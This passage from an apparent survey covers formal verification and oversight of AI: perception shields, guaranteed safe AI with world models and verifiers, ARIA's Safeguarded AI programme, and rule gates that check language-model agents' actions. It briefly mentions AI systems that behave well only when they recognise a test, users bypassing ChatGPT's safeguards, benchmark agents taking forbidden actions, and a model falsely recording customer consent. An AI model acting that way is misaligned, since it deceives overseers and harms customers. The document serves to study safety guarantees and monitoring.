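The shield uses the lowest value. It allows the action if the required belief is 0.5 and blocks it if the required belief is 0.6. Let b be the required belief, and g the minimum chance that an action that is safe in the true state keeps the system in the safe set. Then, with a confidence that the developer chooses:

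```
chance of staying safe for n steps ≥ (b × g)^n
```

The confidence level reflects the randomness in sampling the labelled data. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, exactly known dynamics, a safe initial state, actions that all come from the shield, and error rates in deployment that stay within the measured intervals. The model also assumes that each reading depends only on the current state, not on earlier readings. Glare that lasts for many frames violates this assumption unless the state includes the glare.

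Scarbro and Mangal tested required beliefs up to 0.95. At that level, the theorem guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps of taxiing, even when g is 1. To guarantee a 99% chance, the required belief would have to be 0.9995.

The table compares this shield with a simpler one that uses a single estimate of each error rate. In the obstacle task, a robot must cross a small grid while receiving only three different readings for 50 states. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The results are for the settings with the fewest failures.

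| Shield | Taxiing, failed | Taxiing, stuck | Obstacles, failed | Obstacles, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The interval shield prevented some failures, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed, and only 14% of the obstacle runs finished safely. It was also impractical for the two larger models, which had 82 and 344 states. A version based on sampling needs less computation and ran on all four models, but it lacks the guarantee.

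Scarbro and Mangal also compared the interval shield with the conformal one, using the conformal paper's simulated perception data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Which is better depends on what happens after the system gets stuck, since an aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call the pilot, but one about to land cannot simply stop.

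### Specifying the whole system

All these methods compare the network's output with a true state. An aircraft's distance from a centre line is easy to measure, but defining exactly what counts as a pedestrian is much harder. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) asks how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. A specification written in terms of pixels would have to sort every possible image by whether it shows a person, including images of people in costumes, people half hidden by a parked van, and people on posters. Nobody knows how to write such a specification. Seshia and colleagues consider specifications for learned components hard to write and perhaps impossible for some tasks.

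Their solution is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement does not mention the learned component, and anyone with a measuring device can check whether the car met it. This is a good way to choose what to prove, but the proof still needs some assumption about how the network's output relates to the real distance.

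Perception contracts supply that assumption. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, a contract has to meet two conditions:

1. Its bounds contain everything the real perception module outputs, at least in a stated part of the environment.
2. The system stays within its safe set with any perception module that keeps to those bounds.

A contract for a car might state that the estimated position in the lane is always within 20 centimetres of the true one. If engineers can prove that the controller keeps the car in its lane despite any error up to that size, they don't have to analyse the network's weights, and they can replace the network without repeating the proof. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The case studies in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) are about automated landing.

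The proof covers only the second condition. Researchers check the first by testing the network on data, because the network's output depends on the environment in complicated ways. A neural network verifier cannot easily prove the first condition, since it would need a formal description of every image the camera might take. A contract therefore replaces an unanswerable question about pixels with a clear one about measurable errors, but testing gives only a statistical answer.

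Closed-loop analysis takes the network's error rates into account from the start. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, whose work Scarbro and Mangal build on, replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network reports each state for each true state. A program called a model checker can combine this table with a model of the system's movements to calculate the chance of failure within a given number of steps. For the 15-state taxiing model, Scarbro and colleagues needed at most about 1.5 seconds to analyse 30 steps. The result is reliable only if the table is accurate, and a table measured at one airport in daylight may be wrong at another airport or at dusk.

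*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by replacing the single error rates with intervals and adding a step to validate the model in the environment where the system will operate. The intervals give a nested guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the chance of failure is below a stated bound.

Seshia and colleagues propose that the system also check whether its assumptions hold while it runs. A car could slow down when the light is too poor for its contract to apply. This works for conditions that a separate sensor can detect, such as darkness. It is less reliable if the monitor depends on the same camera as the network, because the same images may cause both to fail.

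Some rules cannot be stated without a symbol such as "pedestrian". The law requires drivers to give way to pedestrians at many crossings, and a rule about distances cannot express that. A car that only keeps its distance from every object will brake for a plastic bag and treat a person waiting at a crossing the same as a lamp post. To follow the law, the car needs a labelling function for "pedestrian", and the evidence that this function works is its error rate on images that people have labelled.

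## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Shields and perception contracts each guarantee a few properties of one machine. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for extending such guarantees to far more capable systems, including AI more intelligent than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defined the family and argued for it. Dalrymple and Skalse's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Sanjit Seshia, who proposed specifying whole systems instead of their learned components.

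The AI system can be an opaque neural network. The developer gives a verifier a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what is acceptable in it. The verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

### The formal definition

The definition has four parts:

```
policy         π : past observations and actions → probabilities of the next action
world model    m : state and action → set of probability distributions
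                   over the next state and observation
specification  ψ : policy and world model → score from 0 to 1
verifier       V : policy and world model → range of estimates for ψ(π, m)
```

The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. If engineers have measured how often a switch fails, the model can use that probability. If they know only that electricity demand will stay below some limit, the model can return every distribution consistent with that limit, and the verifier has to allow for the worst one.

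The score might be the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The system passes if the verifier's whole range lies in a permitted set, for example between 0.9999 and 1.

The formal definition is looser than the name suggests. It lets the verifier estimate a range for the score without requiring that range to contain the true value, and it doesn't require the world model to be accurate. In the same paper's stricter informal version, the verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including too much rather than too little.

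### Why its supporters want more than tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also argue that a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests, and that powerful AI will create situations that no test included. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

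Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 paper, made a bolder claim in 2023, that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). As in proof-carrying code, people would have to trust only the proof checker, even if a powerful, untrusted AI wrote both the program and the proof. An AI cannot find a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is.

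Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build larger systems from sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and come with proofs based on physics. Their nearer-term examples include AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. He gives a verified addition program, like the one MIPS extracted, as an example of what is already possible.

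### A grid controller and an assistant

A power grid makes a good first test because its main safety requirement is a number. Suppose a controller has to keep the grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz (Hz) of 50 Hz. Let x be the difference from 50 Hz:

```
next x         = x + correction + disturbance
correction:      moves x towards 0 by up to 0.3
disturbance:     anything from −0.2 to 0.2
specification:   x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5
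```

If x starts within the limits, the correction leaves it at most 0.2 from zero. The disturbance can then move it to at most 0.4 from zero, which is still within the limits. The same argument applies to every later step, which proves that the frequency never leaves the permitted band.

An assistant built on a language model that answers the public's questions might be required never to deceive anyone. This requirement is much harder to express in the framework than the previous example's, although both can be stated in one sentence of English.

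Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Opaque trained simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
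| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
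| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. The verifier in the small grid example reaches level 10, because anyone can follow the proof. The example's specification is at level 3, and so is its world model if experts have audited the limits on the disturbance. For a proof that a program sorts correctly, the world model can reach level 5, because the result holds whatever happens outside the computer, as long as the computer works.

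### The world model

The grid controller needs few symbols, and instruments can measure all of them. The weak point is the assumed limit on disturbances. If a large power station fails and moves the frequency by 0.4 Hz, x can reach 0.6, even though the proof is correct. Engineers could allow for disturbances of that size, but the proof would then require a controller that can correct by 0.4 Hz instead of 0.3. More cautious assumptions therefore cost money, in this case for extra batteries or generators.

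Nobody can be certain that a limit is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including that doubt in the guarantee. Small chances of error add up over time, as labelling errors do. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong in each one-minute step, the guaranteed probability that the specification holds is 0.87 for a day but only about 0.01 for 30 days. One proposed remedy is to approve the system only for a short period and verify it again before the next. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the total risk only if engineers use the new observations to correct the model.

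Large parts of the world are too complicated for people to model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable probabilistic program, or that a neural network could learn a distribution over many possible theories. The most ambitious version derives the model from physics. They acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough because, for example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

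People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they propose that the model include a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. This suits the grid, because households cannot draw more power than their connections carry, but it works badly for the assistant. If the model allows a user to form any belief after reading any message, even a true and clear answer might mislead, and the verifier has to reject every assistant that says anything informative. The verifier can approve useful answers only if the model rules out some reactions, which requires a theory of how people understand what they read.

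Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world, so if the danger is real, accurate models must be possible. This is a good argument that prediction is possible, but it doesn't establish that a guarantee is. The verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might do and that auditors can check. An AI with a harmful aim only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and its model can be unreadable.

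### The specification

Many safety rules mention harm, so Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition. It uses a causal model, which represents how each variable depends on others and what would change if one of them were different. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the model also contains a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

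1. The outcome is worse than the default.
2. A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the assistant tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and the outcome has a utility of 0.3. Telling them to call an ambulance would have led to a utility of 0.9.

| Default used for comparison | Default utility | Did the advice cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a competent doctor's advice | 0.8 | Yes |
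| The result of no advice at all | 0.2 | No |

The definition can give opposite answers depending on which default is used. Someone still has to choose that default by deciding what people are entitled to expect from the assistant, and also assign utilities to the outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and say that applying it to a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

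Deception raises a further difficulty because it usually involves saying something one believes to be false. The specification would need a predicate for what the assistant believes, and nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from an opaque model. A developer could use a substitute that a computer can check exactly, for instance that every price the assistant quotes must match the company's database. But the assistant could still quote a correct price and leave out a compulsory fee. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law.

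Another route, level 4 of the scale, is to write logical rules that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "pedestrian" or "harm". These networks are labelling functions and have the weaknesses described earlier. For a concept such as "deceptive", people would also have to agree on the labels before engineers could measure the networks' errors.

### The verifier

The three-sentence proof no longer works for a real grid with thousands of connected parts and a neural network in control. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme described below, says that a direct proof of stability may not be feasible and recommends certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical object that guarantees a property if it meets certain conditions.

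The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number, similar to energy. If the number falls at every step until the system settles, the system must be stable. In the small grid without disturbances, the distance from 50 Hz is such a function, because each correction reduces it to zero or closer to zero. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn a suitable function, and the verifier only has to check that the function meets the conditions.

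Checking a learned function still means proving that a neural network has a given property in every permitted state. The best tool in the 2026 verification competition could do this for networks with a few thousand parameters, but a national grid would need much larger networks.

Proving a property of every possible conversation with the assistant is infeasible with current tools. The framework also allows the verifier to check each reply before the user sees it, which is easier because it examines one message instead of every message the assistant could write. This removes much of the search, but the verifier still needs a model of the user and a definition of deception, both of which are missing.

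In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of proving properties of programs. They suggested training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world. The enormous Lean proofs of 2026 have justified their optimism about finding proofs, although general language models, not systems trained this way, wrote many of them. Those proofs concern statements that mathematicians could already write down, and there is no such statement to prove for the assistant.

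### The comparison with differentiable logic

The vocabulary limit applies fully to guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier can protect only what the world model represents and the specification mentions. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The evidence that people misread even short sets of rules applies here too.

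Other problems do not carry over, because the framework does not require learning rules by gradient descent. Engineers can write the world model by hand, or an AI can write it as a program. The deployed network stays unchanged, so the developer does not have to make its weights crisp or extract rules that match it. These difficulties return only if the developer verifies a simplified copy and deploys the original. A verifier also does not have to list every combination of objects. For example, the grid proof covers infinitely many frequencies in a single argument.

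Guaranteed safe AI aims to make the world model readable, rather than the policy as in rule extraction. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than making the policy readable, because the rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. The grid is similar to chess in this respect, but conversation is much less similar, since its "rules" would have to include how people form beliefs.

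### Objections and replies

Critics with experience of formal verification say engineers have known its limits for decades. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with one, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what all human DNA does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

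The supporters' best reply is to choose narrower problems, and the DNA synthesiser shows how much this matters. If it only has to refuse sequences on a fixed list, the verifier can compare strings of letters without modelling any biology. But in one of the 2024 paper's examples, an AI must establish that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully. A cautious rule could reject everything similar to a known pathogen, but it would also block some legitimate research and could miss a dangerous sequence that resembles no known pathogen.

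Some critics cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a verifier does not have to decide every case. It can reject any program it cannot prove safe, and developers can write programs that are easier to prove safe. Such a verifier may still reject many safe and useful systems.

One objection is that nobody can write the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding situations in which two candidates give different answers. This could make auditing much easier, because a person who cannot define harm may still know which of two outcomes is worse. They also say that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. This reply is weaker, because a company can train a model on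 people's ratings without writing down what they value. The resulting model has no guarantee, but the company doesn't need the definition that a guarantee requires.

A world model can also become wrong after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for observations that contradict it and switching to a simpler backup system when they appear. They note that turning the main system off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car. In a power grid, the frequency gives a quick warning, and the grid can disconnect some customers to prevent a wider failure. An AI assistant can refuse to answer, but if a user believes a false statement, the system may never observe anything that reveals the error. A backup system also cannot take back a dangerous design that someone has already downloaded.

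Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but he says that this does not replace work on AI safety, and that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the cost per system should fall, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools but must repeat tests for every new model. They also recommend guarantees as one part of a portfolio that includes testing, which answers the charge that they would neglect other safety work. Whether companies will accept restrictions that competitors can ignore is a political question, and it has already affected the largest programme in the field.

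### The largest working examples

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter promoting British funding for this kind of work, estimates that seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year.

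The work continues because each type of processor needs its own proof. For the AArch64 processor design, Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, proved in 2024 that seL4's code is functionally correct and in 2025 that the code protects data from unauthorised changes. In August 2026, the company completed a proof that a program running on seL4 cannot learn information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). All three results depend on a published list of assumptions, and a proof about how the system starts up was still in progress.

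seL4 fits the framework well. Its world is a processor, its specification concerns access to memory and information, and its verifier is a proof assistant. Such a kernel could keep an AI agent away from files it has no permission to read, whatever the agent's aims. It could not stop the agent from deceiving a user through a channel that it is allowed to use.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set out to build the framework for AI itself through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, directed the programme. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, which announced the first call for researchers, describes the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would combine scientific world models with proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

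The original plan had three parts. The first was a set of mathematical languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs. The second was to develop the machine learning, for which ARIA offered £18 million to a single organisation. The third was to apply the gatekeeper to real problems such as energy networks and clinical trials, and nine teams were working on it by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

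ARIA cancelled the second part in November 2025, shortly after applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and so would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

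ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, attributes the decision to rapid progress, which had falsified the programme's hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. The programme had aimed to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI in that case. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

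Ammann's plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper, but now aims mainly to use AI to produce verified software and hardware. ARIA still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and scientific models later, but the programme ends in 2027.

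ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and does not say that the original framework failed. But the new focus avoids the framework's hardest requirements, because verifying a firewall or an operating system requires only a limited model of its surroundings, and engineers can state many security properties exactly.

### What the programme had delivered by late 2026

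Most of the early money went into theory. In June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, which together aimed to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of them as closed. Other teams were still building the software platform. Galois, a formal methods company, was developing Metron, a set of benchmarks of how well AI can reason formally about code.

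By 2 December, ARIA had also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Production systems are a much harder test than a benchmark of short programs, but the teams had only recently received their funding.

The programme's main page describes only one applied result in detail, which concerns the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply chains, and identified promising uses for the programme's methods. The team is now working with companies to build and test tools. The page reports no AI system in everyday use with a quantitative safety guarantee.

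## Written rules and audit trails around language models

A company that uses a language model for customer service may only need each answer and action to follow company policy, with a record that an auditor can check, rather than a guarantee about the whole system. The simplest method is to put the policy in the model's prompt, which the survey *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. A stricter method leaves the model opaque and puts the policy in a separate program that checks what the model writes or does.

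### A refund claim in four steps

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works and try it on the airline Ryanair's refund policy. In one test, a customer had missed a flight because the airline denied them boarding, and a chatbot told them that they could have a refund. The service checks such an answer in four steps:

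1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules. A person can then inspect and correct them.
2. Language models translate the question and answer into facts and a claim.
3. A solver such as Z3 works out whether the facts are consistent with the rules and whether the claim follows.
4. The service records the facts, the claim, the result and the rules behind it.

With simplified names, the first two steps produced this:

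```
rule 1: if flight_operated and not travelled, then not refund_due
rule 2: if reason = denied_boarding, then refund_due

facts:  flight_operated, not travelled, reason = denied_boarding
claim:  refund_due
```

The solver reported that the facts were impossible, because rule 1 forbids the refund and rule 2 requires it. The error came from the first step, when the model translated the policy's broad opening statement without its exceptions. That statement denies refunds to passengers who don't travel if the flight operated, and the exceptions are listed in a later section. Since the record named both rules, a person could find the mistake and add the exceptions to rule 1. If the model had left out rule 2, the service would have rejected the chatbot's correct answer, and no contradiction would have revealed the error.

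An error at the second step can be harder to notice. The policy also offers refunds when a departure is at least five hours late. Suppose a customer writes, "I waited at the airport for five hours and then went home," and the chatbot promises a refund. The translator records a five-hour delay, but the flight was only three hours late and the customer had arrived two hours early. The solver approves the answer, and the log shows the right rule correctly applied to a wrong fact. The airline could avoid this error by taking the delay from its flight records instead of the conversation.

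### What Amazon's figures show

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. By this measure, a service that approved nothing would score 100%. This is different from the logical soundness discussed earlier for extracted rules.

The test used 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, each checked three times. Human annotators supplied the correct answers. Amazon's researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing "yes" to "no". They acknowledge that these may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. Their version of the dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. The table compares the service with a language model that reads the policy and judges the answer.

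| Method | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| One language model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

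Even in the service's strictest setting, about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. The share was only slightly higher for the judge with extended reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and that judge approved almost four times as many correct answers. In this test the service made fewer wrong approvals mainly because it approved far fewer answers.

Amazon defends the check by arguing that a wrong approval can do real harm, while an answer that fails can go to a human or back to the chatbot for revision. The solver can also find combinations that a language model overlooks. In one example, a chatbot said that $35.40 was not enough for a senior to enter a park, and two Claude models accepted the answer. The solver found that the senior could buy $15 worth of credits for $9 and get in for a total of $35.34, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

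The results in the table used uncorrected rules. A person spent several hours correcting those for the Ryanair policy. On 62 test cases, this raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. Because the test had only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as 15%.

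Checking every rule would take much longer for a large policy. The service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document. Few organisations would write that many by hand, but these counts don't measure how accurate the translation is.

### When repeated translations agree

Requiring several translations to agree helps if the translators make different mistakes. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, tested this on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written in English. They generated ten translations of each statement and used Z3 to group the ones that were logically equivalent. The largest group was likely to be correct when it was much larger than the rest, but it was unreliable when the translations were spread over many groups.

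The best small model that Hou and colleagues trained produced a correct translation on the first attempt in 44% of cases, and at least once in ten attempts in 55%. In the other 45%, none of the ten attempts was correct, so no voting method could have picked a correct translation. Another model, Qwen3-14B, scored 43% with either one attempt or ten. Larger models would probably do better, but repeated attempts cannot correct a misunderstanding that they all share.

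A translation can also be wrong without changing the solver's result. For example, if a rule requires a number to be above a limit and the translation reverses the comparison, some number can satisfy each version, so a solver that checks only whether a solution exists returns "yes" for both. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations by language models that ran without errors. Of these, 260 gave the same result as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it.

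Singh and colleagues then measured how well different methods detect such errors. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Checking whether five translations agreed scored 86%. Translating the logic back into English and comparing it with the original scored only 58%, on a smaller set of examples. A language model trained to recognise equivalent translations scored 96%. That is high enough to be useful, but the final check then depends on another opaque model.

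The choice of formal language also affects how accurately a language model writes constraints. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), gemma4-31b had an F1 score of 0.99 when it used CPMpy, a Python library, and 0.72 when it used DIMACS, a bare format in which numbers stand for variables. Developers can therefore avoid some errors by choosing a different formal language, without needing a better model.

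An ambiguous policy may have no single correct translation. An and colleagues found that Ryanair's five-hour rule does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim a refund. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the sentence. This rules out readings that the grammar cannot support, but the airline still has to decide which acceptable reading it meant.

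Some systems add a formal proof to the translation. *interwhen* (2026) turns a rule about refund methods into a check that runs before an agent cancels an order, and proves in Lean that the check matches its specification. But a language model wrote the specification from the policy, so the proof does not rule out a misreading of the policy.

### Rules that block an agent's actions

Actions are easier to check than answers in one respect, because an action such as issuing a refund is already specified precisely by the name of a software tool and its inputs. A gate can examine this request before the tool runs. Several groups have tested gates on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy.

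In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the benchmark's policies and measured how often the rules were defective. They found that 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop could not work as written. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past this step.

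Simple checks against the list of tools caught these defects, but not working rules with the wrong meaning. In a test with a phone company's policy, the original instruction was to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule forbade requesting payment when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the reversal by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

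Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, used a language model to draft rules in Lean and then corrected them by hand. The 45 rules cover 43 tools. Lean proofs show that the gate applies the rules exactly as their formal definition requires. In both systems, the gate ignores the agent's claims, so an agent cannot get an action approved by saying that the customer has agreed.

| System and task | Forbidden actions without the gate | Forbidden actions with the gate | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with the gate |
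|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, three domains | At least 33 | 0 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| NOMOS, airline | 234 of 353 | 3 of 116 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | 188 of 611 | 40 of 582 | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The gates stopped many forbidden actions, and none of the differences in completed tasks is statistically significant. However, the airline agent also made far fewer changes to bookings when the gate was on.

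The benchmark's scoring program measured task completion, but each group supplied its own standard for forbidden actions. Sankar and colleagues counted violations of the rules their gate enforces, so their count of zero shows that the gate works as designed, not that the rules capture the policy. When they asked a language model to compare the agents' actions with the original policy, it still flagged 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7% without the gate. Some of these flags were that model's mistakes. Others involved requirements that had no Lean rule, or cases where a different model, standing in for a confirmation screen, falsely recorded customer consent.

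Yu and colleagues used a stricter test. They wrote separate reference rules by hand, then had another language model judge 160 of the actions. When the judge saw the full policy, it agreed with the reference rules only half the time. When it saw only the clauses that the rules covered, it disagreed with them 77 times. The judge made a factual error in 30 of these cases, and 43 came from different readings of the policy. Many of those 43 were about whether a customer's single "yes" covers one change or several. Under the more lenient reading, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

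Three disagreements revealed faults in the reference rules. After Yu and colleagues corrected the rules, the measured violation rate for the shop with the gate on rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. The rate rose because the gate had no rule for either of the two clauses involved.

A gate that covers more of a policy is not necessarily more useful. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) studied a medical records policy of 88 rules that a language model had drafted. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated more of the policy automatically and replayed recorded runs of medical agents through the resulting gate. On ordinary tasks, it blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken the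 policy that often, or the rules may be too strict for normal work. The results do not show which, because Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the gate covered, not whether agents could still do their jobs.

### Predicates that rest on a model's judgement

Language models relax the vocabulary limit. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that people often have to specify purely symbolic representations by hand. Yu and colleagues still did this, preparing 34 predicates, such as "the cabin is basic economy", with code to check whether each is true. The language model could only choose among these predicates.

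In *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), language models write the predicates as well. Each predicate is a plain-English question that a small model answers, and ordinary code combines the answers. One task is to check whether a support agent passes a customer to a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved issue three times. A language model judges whether differently worded messages are about the same issue, which code cannot do reliably, and code counts them. On four tasks with human-labelled answers, the programs scored 78% to 87%, while the same small model scored 38% to 60% when it read the whole policy and judged directly.

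The programs also gave more consistent answers. On one task, two open models that ran them changed their answer at least once in five attempts on 5% to 7% of examples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning models that read the policy directly. Consistent answers are easier to audit but can still be wrong. Mazza and Levi say that a program's correctness depends on how the strong model that guided its construction understood the policy.

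With this method, a developer could give a checker a predicate for deception, or at least part of it, such as "this reply leaves out a compulsory fee". Hand-written rules would struggle to recognise every way a reply could leave out the fee. But the language model becomes the labelling function, so any guarantee depends on its error rate, and small error rates add up here too when a decision needs many answers.

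*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) asks a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. If the model can do both or neither, the logic does not have to treat the statement as true or false. This makes some of the model's uncertainty visible, but it does not help when the model is confidently wrong.

### The case for neurosymbolic auditing

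Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, argue that current standards mostly check whether a company has procedures for managing risk, not whether its AI system's decisions are correct. They propose that an auditable system needs three abilities:

- **Verification:** proving that the system obeys a stated rule.
- **Traceability:** recording the chain of reasoning that led to a decision.
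- **Correction:** fixing the system's behaviour without retraining it.

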